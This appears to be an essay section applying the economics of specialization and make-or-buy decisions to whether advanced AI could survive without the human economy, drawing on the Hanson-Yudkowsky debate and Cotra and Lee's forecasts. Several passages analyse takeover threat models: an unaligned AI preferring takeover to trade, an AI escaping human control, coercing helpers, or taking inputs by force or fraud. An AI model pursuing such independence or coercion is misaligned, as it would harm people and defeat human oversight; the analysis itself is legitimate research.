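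Scarcity is an indirect sign of specialization, because an occupation may be rare for other reasons. Paris is also the capital, and many companies have their head offices there, with jobs that do not exist in a branch factory. Duranton and Jayet tested other ways of identifying specialists and reached the same conclusion. They also noted that outsourcing could hide some of the division of labor, because a bookkeeper who moves from a furniture factory to an accounting firm joins a different industry in the census. Stigler's theory predicts such moves, but a comparison of occupations within each industry is not designed to detect them.

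The table summarizes what these studies imply for Stigler's claim that firms hand stages to separate specialists as their market grows.

| Study | Data | Finding | Support for Stigler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | British manufacturing, 1980–1992 | Integration falls and then rises as more firms enter the buying industry | Mixed |
| Atalay and colleagues | American shipments, 1993 and 1997 | About half of supplying plants ship nothing within their own firm | Not a direct test |
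| Taleb | German manufacturing, 2003–2018 | Integration depends on research and on whether inputs are domestic or foreign | Not a direct test |
| Holmes | American factories, 1987 | Plants with more neighbors buy more inputs, but only in clustered industries | Yes, for plants |
| Boehm and Oberfield | Indian factories, 1989–2015 | Plants give up steps when demand rises and add them when it falls | Yes, for plants |
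| Baumgardner | American physicians | Doctors do a narrower range of work in larger markets | Workers only |
| Garicano and Hubbard | Lawyers | More lawyers work in specialized firms in larger markets | Partial: fields, not stages |
| Duranton and Jayet | French census, 1990 | Scarce occupations are more common in large cities | Workers only |

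## The dispute over whether advanced AI could do without the wider economy

Nobody has observed an advanced AI operating without outside suppliers, so there is no evidence comparable to Holmes's hosiery factories or the Indian tariff data. Writing on the question consists of arguments and personal forecasts, which can't settle it but do show which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

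In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), the American economist Robin Hanson argued that people who expect dramatic new technology also tend to expect far too much autarky, or getting by without trade. His examples include colonies in space, small factories that could build anything, and a "local singularity", in which one research group improves its own technology until it can take over the world. In each case, a small part of the economy would need very little from the rest.

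Hanson thought this assumption came naturally because human minds evolved in small, self-sufficient tribes. People have since become rich by specializing and trading over long distances, and he suspected their intuitions had not caught up. This might explain why futurists make the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is wrong.

Hanson's economic reasons are stronger. Progress in one place depends on progress elsewhere. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, but a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. He also noted that small isolated producers are becoming more capable, but so are small producers that trade, and the traders remain far ahead.

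Suppose a new machine lets a village make 90 percent of its goods as cheaply as anyone in the world. The village can use the machine and still import the other 10 percent, so the machine gives it no reason to stop trading. But if the machine could make everything that cheaply, trade would save the village nothing, and even a small transaction cost would make buying goods more expensive than making them. Hanson's comparison therefore holds only while specialists keep some cost advantage.

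Hanson doubted that any machine would remove that advantage soon. At the time, manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of GDP, and manufacturers' physical capital for about 5 percent. Nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom, could directly lower only the cost of that capital. A factory that needed no outside help would also have to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery, all in a single device. He said this required artificial intelligence "far more advanced than we presently possess", so his objection weakens as AI improves.

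He was skeptical about AI too. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone made a single program with broad common sense. That prediction now looks wrong, since one language model can write code, hold a conversation and answer questions about history. But these models run on chips from one of the most specialized supply chains in the world, so an AI with the knowledge to do many jobs can still depend on other producers for everything physical.

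Hanson accepted that high levels of autarky are physically possible, but asked whether people would choose it after weighing the benefits against the costs. He pointed out that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build than colonies in space, and hardly anyone wants to build them.

### Yudkowsky and the factory that supplies itself

In late 2008 Hanson reused the essay in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

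Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the best ones to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which in the 1960s was building computer tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

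Yudkowsky replied in a post called "Total Nano Domination" that someone like Engelbart controls very little of his own supply chain. He has to buy chips and electricity from outside companies, so he can't make the chips better or the electricity cheaper. A group that handles more stages of production itself can use its own inventions to reduce more of its costs.

Suppose a product costs $100, of which the firm spends $20 on its own stage of production and $80 on bought inputs. If better tools halve the cost of the firm's own stage three times, that stage falls to $2.50 and the product still costs $82.50. If the firm did every stage itself and the tools cut all its costs by the same proportion, the product would cost $12.50. This assumes that one set of tools can improve every stage equally, and it ignores the suppliers' own research, which a firm that made everything would lose and have to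 replace. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about these two points.

Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology as his example because it fits the assumption well. A factory that builds things from atoms can get its materials from the environment, and it can supply its own energy if it can make solar cells. He imagined sending a modern computer, with its software, back to 1950. Its owner could not use it to take over the world, because nobody then could make more chips like it. The owner of a nanofactory with a large library of designs might be able to, because the factory could make more factories.

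He could believe that nanotechnology would develop gradually, without such a factory arriving suddenly or anyone gaining a decisive lead. A machine might make 25, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside, so several countries could approach full self-replication together. Design would also remain difficult. He noted that people control every bit in a computer, yet need an international network of millions of programmers to make computers do what they want.

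Yudkowsky concluded that self-supply makes races less stable. Today a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 percent still has to get it manufactured, which gives competitors time to react. A group that could turn a design straight into products would not have to wait. Yudkowsky then supposed that the group also had simulated human researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people. For them, a fifty-minute lead would amount to almost a year of work.

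Hanson answered that automation does not imply local production, because a factory with no human workers can still buy parts from other automated factories, each of which specializes in one kind of work. Yudkowsky replied that although information is extremely easy to send, a typical computer had its own general-purpose processors and did not send hard calculations to distant specialized ones.

That example now favors Hanson. People send their questions to AI models in distant data centers full of specialized chips, because the equipment is expensive and many users can share it. Cheap communication enlarged the market for computing, which let suppliers specialize, as Smith would have expected. But this doesn't show that manufacturing will follow the same pattern once AI can run it.

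#### Trading or taking over

Yudkowsky thought an AI with a decisive lead might not care about the gains from trade. He imagined an AI that does not share human values and gets nanotechnology first. Sharing technology and trading is worth 10 units to it, while taking over the universe is worth 1,000, so it takes over. Hanson replied that someone who expects a fight to the finish could say the same of any technology, and that Yudkowsky needed a further argument that AI would be different from earlier inventions.

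The payoffs apply only if the AI can already take over, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky described how that ability would depend on how abruptly technology advances. If progress is smooth, nobody can pull far ahead even by keeping secrets. If it is steeper, a participant can dominate by withholding its advances, but not if everyone shares. If it includes sudden jumps, one discovery may put its owner beyond competition even after years of sharing. He placed nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third.

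Hanson had also listed interdependence as one of the conditions that keep a leader from pulling far ahead, because suppliers gain when their customers do. This applies to AI developers now, since much of their spending goes to Nvidia, TSMC and other chip companies.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, thought that the choice between isolated and connected producers left out the most important case. A company such as Google can take what it needs from the rest of the world without giving back everything it builds. It then has an improving collection of tools that outsiders can't use, and it gives up only the money it could have made by selling them.

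This is probably the best objection to Hanson's comparison, because such a company gets most of the benefits of the worldwide division of labor without sharing what gives it its lead. But it has to sell something to pay its suppliers, and they can stop delivering. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips but needs other companies to make them. This arrangement could help a company get ahead without making it any more able to survive alone.

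### An AI economy inside the human one

AIs might also separate from the human economy without new production methods, if they find it much easier to deal with each other than with people. An economy is a network of people and organizations that trade, and its boundaries lie where trading becomes difficult. Two AI-run firms might agree on a specification and check each other's work in seconds, while a contract with a human-run firm takes weeks.

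The make-or-buy condition can represent this. Suppose a supplier has fixed costs of $1,000 a year and faces demand for 4,000 units, 800 of them from AI-run firms.

| | Human-run supplier for everyone | AI-run supplier for AI-run firms only |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 4,000 | 800 |
| Fixed cost per unit | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| Transaction cost per unit for an AI-run firm | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Total, before other production costs | $2.25 | $1.75 |

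Splitting the market raises everyone's production costs. The AI-run firms' own supplier has a fixed cost per unit five times as high, but the firms still do better because they save more than that on transaction costs. The human-run supplier has to spread its fixed cost over the remaining 3,200 units, so its other customers pay about $0.06 more per unit.

The separation depends on the difference between the two transaction costs. If AI also cut the AI-run firms' cost of dealing with the human-run supplier to less than $1.50 a unit, they would stay with that supplier. That seems quite possible, because people can use AI to write contracts and check deliveries too. Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect friction among AIs. He thought AI projects with different values were less likely to cooperate than Engelbart and his fellow scientists were.

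Even if this happened, it would not be autarky in Hanson's sense, because the AI-run firms would still specialize and buy from each other. They could divide the work more finely as their number grew. They might also keep buying minerals, land or electricity from people, which would keep the two economies connected even if most of the growth took place in one of them.

### Cotra and Lee on when AI could survive alone

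In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, replaced the general question with a specific test. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to repair their buildings and power supply. To grow, they might at first fit more copies onto the chips they had. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers and power stations. Over longer periods they would need to replace scarce materials, adapt to pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

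The test covers both what AI can do and what people have installed. If AI could run power stations but humans still ran all of them, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra doubts that this gap would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own production. If suppliers were slow to automate, she adds, AI companies could try to vertically integrate. Swift did much the same when he built his own cold warehouses instead of persuading others to build them.

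Hanson's objection to small isolated groups also doesn't apply to her test, because the population doesn't have to be small. The population could include most of the world's mines and chip factories, with as fine a division of labor as they have now, as long as it can manage without people.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, which means by early 2036. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median is about fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They explained their reasons to each other in a 2026 interview, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

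#### Robots

Lee's main reason is that physical technology usually spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years before the interview, he saw delivery robots carrying lunches around George Mason University and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. They worked, and the company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labor and thin profit margins held them back. Once a robot can do what a human body can, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to reach the 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones that would replace people.

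He also thinks no such robot exists yet. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a body can work for decades while repairing itself. Cotra thinks current robots are of little use mainly because the software controlling them isn't good enough. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful very quickly. She is less sure about hands, and would like to know whether nobody can build a great one even for $100 million or whether it just isn't profitable yet. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

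Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They distrust that trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The tightest limit they found is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any reducers.

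Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared. They judge that producers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output kept growing quickly after that, there could be 100 million robots before 2040. Lee's ten to twenty years for this step may therefore be too long, but their estimate assumes the capable robot that he says is missing.

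Durability matters as much as output. If factories make 10 million robots a year, the number in use levels off at 50 million if each lasts five years, but at 5 million if each lasts six months. Robots with better hands may also be slower to make, since some new designs need far more gears and motors. Lee accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots could do most jobs even with poor hands, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

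#### Remote mines and the last 1 percent of the work

Lee thinks factories will generally keep using specialized robots, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid and a person can carry the parts to it. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and then expand, still employing people for the part the robots can't do.

The work left for people would be scattered over a very large number of places. If an industry needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machines get stuck. Suppose robots do 99 percent of the work that once took 100 million people. The rest would fully occupy 1 million people. But if it is spread over 2 million sites, and each needs one person there at all hours in three shifts, it would take 6 million people, who would be idle most of the time. As with Smith's Highland nailer, no single site has enough work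 to keep a specialist busy.

Cotra asked whether an AI population could get by with one thousand or a few thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and earpieces and did what the AI told them. Lee expects such an arrangement to become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but expects it to need tens of millions of people. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population already takes tens of millions, so the two differ mostly about how fast that number will fall.

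In 2008 Yudkowsky gave a reason why firms would want to automate the last 1 percent. As long as a few people remain on the factory floor, the machines can't run at full speed and the firm still needs a personnel department, so the firm gets much of the gain only when the last person leaves. This argument is convincing for a chip factory that runs all day, but much less so for a mine where the machines get stuck once a week.

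#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that aren't in any book. Franklin had made a similar point about workmen who emigrate alone.

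Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AIs will be able to rediscover what is missing through reading and experiment. Her first answer is plausible for chip factories, whose output is in great demand. But as the interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out, chips depend on thousands of other products, and companies may not find it worthwhile to train an AI on each of them.

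This is a problem of fixed costs. If training an AI for one task costs $10 million, a company will pay that to automate a task that costs $100 million a year in wages, but not one that costs $100,000. Cotra's solution is to train one general-purpose robotics system on a wide range of physical tasks, so that it can learn new ones at little extra cost. Developers would then spread the fixed cost over all the tasks, as Brown and Sharpe spread the cost of designing a lathe over makers of rifles, bicycles and cash registers. AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad training, and she expects the same to happen with physical work.

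Cotra also thinks that AI could bypass robots. Very intelligent systems might direct laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and need neither chip factories nor mines in Chile. This idea is close to Yudkowsky's nanofactory, and such machines would make most of Lee's objections irrelevant. Lee doesn't rule them out, but he thinks they could take decades to develop. Because the technology doesn't exist, neither of them has much evidence about it.

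### Surviving without people and gaining by it

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three thresholds for automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce some output without human help, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. No major industry has reached even adequacy. Tractors do a great deal of farm work, but they would produce nothing without people.

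She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She expects research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could learn physical skills from much less data, so getting production to the same point would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

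Some evidence supports the part about research. *Import AI 455* (Clark 2026) reports METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours for a model released in early 2026, and Cotra thought 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. But these tasks are done on a computer, so they provide very little evidence about robotic hands or worn-out motors, and the step Lee doubts is the one Cotra describes as mainly a matter of installation.

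Their forecasts also rest on different views of what superhuman research could achieve. Cotra said in an 80,000 Hours interview that by 2050 the world could well have changed as much as it has since people were hunter-gatherers. Someone who expects 10,000 years' worth of progress in 25 years will not regard hands or repair costs as lasting obstacles, while they will seem lasting to someone who thinks AI will speed up research but still have to wait for experiments, construction and wear tests.

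The thresholds also explain how Cotra and Hanson could both be right. Self-sufficiency, the ability of AI to support itself without people, roughly requires adequacy in production. Hanson asked whether anyone would choose to stop trading, and on economic grounds an AI would do that only near supremacy, when human help was worth less than the trouble of arranging it. Between the two thresholds, an AI population could survive alone but would be poorer. Hanson's reasoning implies it would keep trading during that period unless, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example, it wanted something people would not let it have.

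Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count how many people it still needs, and track that number over time. If it falls to a few thousand, an AI might be able to recruit or coerce enough helpers to do without everyone else, long before it could do without people entirely.

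## What market size predicts for an isolated advanced AI

An isolated AI obtains nothing from outside producers, so by definition it makes everything it uses, whatever its size. Market size affects how much each thing costs to make and what the AI has to go without. An AI population that could survive without people might still find it cheaper to buy from them. Whether it would choose isolation depends on how the added costs and shortages compare with the cost and risk of relying on suppliers.

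An AI may be cut off from suppliers, be able to buy in a large economy, need inputs that nobody sells, or be large enough to keep its own specialists fully employed. Several of these can be true at once, because the make-or-buy condition applies to each input separately.

### Cut off from suppliers

An isolated AI's market is only as large as its own demand. Suppose a stage of production has fixed costs of $1,000 a year. These come to $10 a unit for an AI that needs 100 units a year and $1.25 for one that needs 800. If the product is worth only $6 a unit, the smaller AI will do without it. A small isolated AI would therefore have more expensive goods and fewer kinds of them, just as Smith's Highland farmer could bake his own bread but could hardly have made a clock.

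Chips are a more serious problem than bread. If a factory cost $16.8 billion, like the first phase of Terafab, and lasted five years, it would add $336,000 to the cost of each chip for an AI that needed 10,000 chips a year, but only $3,360 for one that needed a million. An isolated AI would also have to make the lithography machines, the mirrors inside them and the tools for polishing the mirrors, each with its own fixed cost.

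### Able to buy in a large economy

Suppose that other users need 3,600 units a year. As in the earlier example, the fixed cost is $1,000, and buying is cheaper only if sharing the fixed cost saves more than the transaction cost of $2 a unit. The last column of the table shows how much more the AI would spend each year if it had to make the input itself.

| Units the AI needs | Saving per unit from sharing | Cheaper choice | Yearly cost of isolation |
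|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9.73 | Buy | $773 |
| 400 | $2.25 | Buy | $100 |
| 800 | $1.02 | Make | $0 |

The AI stops buying at about 445 units, and would stop at 500 however large the outside economy was.

Most of the cost of isolation therefore comes from inputs that the AI needs in small quantities. Suppose it uses 800 units each of 100 inputs and 100 units each of another 900. Isolation adds nothing to the cost of the first group and about $696,000 a year to the cost of the second. A growing AI that cares only about cost would start making its main inputs early and keep buying the many minor ones. It would have to grow about four and a half times before making those was cheaper than buying them.

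This calculation assumes that the supplier's only advantage is scale. If the supplier also had know-how that saved $3 a unit, the AI would buy from it at any size, because $3 is more than the transaction cost. Companies such as TSMC and ASML now know far more about their own stages of production than any AI does. If AI learned to do this work as well as they do, only their scale would give a large AI a reason to keep buying from them.

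### Needing inputs that nobody sells

A large economy doesn't help the AI obtain an input that nobody else uses. The AI has no one to share a supplier with, so it makes the input itself, even if it buys nearly everything else. Stigler expected young industries to make their own inputs for the same reason, and Fairchild had to make its own furnaces when no manufacturer would build them.

An AI might continue to make many of its own inputs if its needs kept changing. Suppose suppliers take three years to learn to make a new input, and the AI replaces the oldest tenth of its inputs with new ones every year. It would then have to make about 30 percent of its inputs itself at any time. If it replaced a third of them every year, it would have to make almost all of them, and would be close to self-sufficient even if it hadn't planned to be.

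Suppliers could use AI to learn faster too. If they needed only six months to learn to make a new input, an AI that replaced a third of its inputs each year would have to make only about 17 percent of them itself at any given time. The AI could also teach suppliers, as Texas Instruments taught a furnace maker, although its competitors could then buy the same input.

### Large enough to employ its own specialists

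Suppose a specialized plant can make 4,000 units a year. An AI that needs 400 would use only a tenth of its own plant's capacity. One that needs 4,000 could use all of it, at a fixed cost of $0.25 a unit. Sharing a supplier with the other users would save it only about $0.12 more, far less than the $2 transaction cost.

A large advanced AI and a small AI that has lost its suppliers both make all their own inputs, but for opposite reasons. The large one has the fine division of labor of a large economy, while the small one makes nearly everything inefficiently. Self-sufficiency alone therefore doesn't show whether an AI is large or small.

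### Cheaper machines and riskier suppliers

The point where the AI stops buying depends on the fixed cost and the transaction cost. The other users' demand stays at 3,600 units throughout the table.

| Situation | Fixed cost | Transaction cost per unit | AI makes its own above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $1,000 | $2.00 | 445 units |
| Cheap general-purpose machinery | $200 | $2.00 | 97 units |
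| Suppliers may cut it off | $1,000 | $4.00 | 235 units |
| AI makes dealing with suppliers easier | $1,000 | $0.50 | 1,430 units |

General-purpose machinery lowers the fixed cost because one machine can do many jobs. Hanson discussed an extreme form, a refrigerator-sized factory that could make any ordinary consumer product from a few standard chemicals. But flexible machines are often slower or more wasteful than specialized ones. Suppose one costs $200 a year and adds $3 to the cost of each unit. An AI that needs 100 units a year would pay $5 a unit to make them, so it would still buy from a supplier with a specialized machine, which charges $2.27. If it had no suppliers, it would use the flexible machine, because $5 is less than the $10 a unit it would otherwise pay. Isolation would then cost it $273 a year more than buying, instead of $773.

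The risk of losing a supplier has the same effect as a higher transaction cost. A 10 percent chance each year of a cutoff that would cost the AI $20 for every unit it needs adds $2 a unit. An AI that needs 400 units would then make its own, while one that needs 100 would still buy. The risk might come from a supplier that demands better terms once the AI depends on it, or from a government that orders suppliers to stop. Either way, people who threaten to cut off an AI give it a reason to depend less on them. It might protect itself more cheaply by keeping a stockpile or using two suppliers.

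### What countries show about size and trade

Nobody has measured these costs for an AI. The nearest evidence concerns countries that trade little and populations that lost contact with everyone else.

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, argue that a large home population and foreign trade can substitute for each other. In their model, the effective size of a country's market is

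*S* + (1 − *S*)*ω*

where *S* is its share of world population and *ω* is its openness, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for completely free trade. If *ω* is 0.5, a country with 1 percent of the world's people has a market of 50.5 percent, and isolation would reduce it to 1 percent. A country with half the world's people would go from 75 percent to 50 percent. Isolation costs the small country 98 percent of its market and the large one only a third.

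To test this, they used data on up to 113 countries from the 1960s to the 1990s. They estimated how growth in income per person varied with population, openness (imports plus exports relative to GDP), and the combination of the two. The table shows their estimates, adjusted for initial income and other influences on growth.

| Change | Country or level of openness | Effect on yearly growth, in percentage points |
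|---|---|---|
| Openness rises by 42 points | Seychelles, the smallest country | +1.40 |
| | Mali, the median, with 6.6 million people | +0.42 |
| | A country the size of France | About 0 |
| Population is ten times larger | Argentina, where trade was 15% of GDP | +0.78 |
| | South Korea, where trade was 54% of GDP | +0.33 |
| | A country where trade is 82% of GDP | About 0 |

We would expect this pattern if isolation hurt an AI most when it was small. But trade can also bring in technology and foreign investment or improve a country's institutions, and Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that studies of trade and growth rarely separate these effects from market size. Growth may also cause trade, so Alesina and colleagues tried to account for this by using geography, such as whether a country is an island, to predict its openness. The overall pattern remained, but some estimates were no longer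 statistically significant. If we extend their estimates to a country with no trade, a tenfold larger population adds about 0.95 points, but hardly any modern country has had no trade.

Other economists doubt that national size matters much. Rose, in *Size Really Doesn't Matter*, compared 200 countries over forty years and found little link between population and income, health, education or the quality of institutions. Small countries did trade more. Alesina and colleagues would reply that this trade makes up for their small size, so a comparison that leaves it out understates the effect of size. If so, Rose's result is reassuring for a small AI that trades but not for an isolated one.

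Ramondo, Rodríguez-Clare and Saborío-Rodríguez (2013), in *Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects*, think that trade explains only part of the result, because large countries also have to move goods between their own regions. Without the cost of moving those goods, their model predicts that Denmark's productivity should be 41 percent of the American level, even though Denmark trades a lot. With the cost included, it predicts 88 percent, close to the actual 91 percent. They chose the model's parameters to fit data from rich countries, so the close match shows only that internal costs could explain the pattern.

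A large AI would have internal costs too. Its copies might exchange instructions almost for free, but it would still have to move ore to a smelter and spare parts to a distant mine. Its advantage from size would therefore be smaller than in the earlier calculation for 4,000 units.

A country can also be politically independent while trading with others. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, argue that free trade makes it easier for small groups to form their own states, because they can sell abroad what their home market is too small to absorb. The number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002, although much of the increase came from the end of colonial rule and the breakup of the Soviet Union. An AI that wanted to escape human control might similarly want to keep trading with people.

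#### Japan before and after isolation

Japan is a rare case of a country that went from almost complete isolation to nearly free trade within a few years. It opened in the late 1850s after being closed for more than two centuries. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) values Japan's later imports and exports at the prices of 1851–1853, when it was still closed. Suppose that a bale of silk and a sack of sugar had the same price in isolation, and that Japan could now exchange 100 bales for 200 sacks. At the old prices, it gained the equivalent of 100 sacks. This method gives an upper limit on the gain, because each extra bale becomes more expensive to produce as output rises.

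Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown found that trade would have raised Japan's income in its last years of isolation by at most 8 to 9 percent. J. Richard Huber had suggested in 1971 that the gain might have been as much as 65 percent, but he relied on price changes for a few important goods.

The small figure suggests that a populous economy can be isolated without being much poorer at first. But Bernhofen and Brown measured only the gain from exchanging goods that each country could already produce relatively cheaply. Their model rules out increasing returns, and they chose years before Japan imported foreign production methods. So the estimate leaves out the gain Smith described and any loss from what an isolated country fails to learn.

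### Populations that lost contact with everyone else

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, studied how isolation affected learning over a much longer period. In his model, each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone in contact can use the invention. A population twice as large therefore improves its technology twice as fast.

When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometer, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest. By 1500, their technology ranked in order of land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia was third. Its people were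 hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, which the Tasmanians lacked. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

Tasmanians also lost some skills during what Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls the longest isolation in human history. Archaeologists have found that they once made bone tools and later forgot how, though they probably also invented a simple boat. A small population can lose difficult skills because each generation has few experts to learn from and copies them imperfectly.

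Kremer calculated that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order if technology had nothing to do with population, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. These odds treat every order as equally likely. They would be misleading if larger regions also had better climates, crops or animals to domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of population.

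His model's numerical predictions were less successful. When he set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of the 0.36 he used as the estimate. Its predictions for Australia and Tasmania were much closer. He called some of the assumptions behind this exercise "heroic".

Hanson gave no figures for his claim that small isolated regions grew more slowly. The evidence supports it but concerns complete isolation. Ashraf, Galor and Özak (2009), in *Isolation and Development*, found that being somewhat remote may even help. They calculated the travel time by land to each country's capital from everywhere else in the Old World. The average ranged from 5.5 weeks for Georgia to 12.1 for Malaysia. An extra week was associated with 38 percent more people per square kilometer in 1500 and 39 percent higher income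 per person in 2000.

They suggest that remote societies suffered fewer attacks and had to develop more of their own technology. But they left out sub-Saharan Africa and the Americas, and in their data from 1500, countries further from the nearest center of advanced technology did worse. In *Cultural Diversity, Geographical Isolation, and the Origin of the Wealth of Nations*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) later found that isolation helped agricultural societies but lowered income per person during industrialization. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 39 percent figure. An AI that needed chips and robots would depend on long chains of production, so industrial economies are probably the better comparison.

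### Where the comparison with people fails

The most important difference is that an AI can copy knowledge with almost no effort. Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools when nobody was left to teach it, but an isolated AI could store everything it knew and give it to every new copy. Tasmania's decline is therefore poor evidence that an isolated AI would forget how to do things. Its slow progress is better evidence of how an isolated AI would fare, because the AI would still have to discover anything it did not already know.

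Even that comparison holds only if the AI is cut off from outside ideas. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because it could use technology invented elsewhere. An AI that bought nothing but could read other people's research would lack outside goods, as Tasmania did, but could still use outside ideas.

Cheap copying also lowers fixed costs. Suppose $700 of the $1,000 in the earlier example pays for training and design, and the other $300 pays for equipment. If the AI and its suppliers could both copy the knowledge for free, the AI would start making its own inputs at about 144 units instead of 445. The $300 would remain because equipment such as a furnace still has to be built.

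Kremer's assumption about inventors may not apply to AI either. A thousand copies of one model may have much the same ideas, so twice as many copies might make far fewer than twice as many discoveries. But an AI population can grow as fast as it gets new chips, while human populations take decades to grow. For an isolated AI, the number of copies available for research would depend on how many chips its own factories could make, and so on the size of its market.

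An AI would also need fewer kinds of goods than people do, since it does not eat or wear clothes. This removes many stages of production, but some that remain, such as chipmaking, have among the highest fixed costs of any industry.

### Ownership, human suppliers and force

As with the cafés' roastery, the theory does not predict whether an AI population's specialists would have one owner or be separate firms.

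Market size also does not predict whether people would be among the specialists, which depends on whether they could do some work more cheaply than machines, after counting the trouble of dealing with them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical work.

Finally, the make-or-buy condition assumes that a buyer pays for what it gets. If an AI could take what it needed by force or fraud for less than the purchase price, we could not predict from the size of the market whether the AI would pay.
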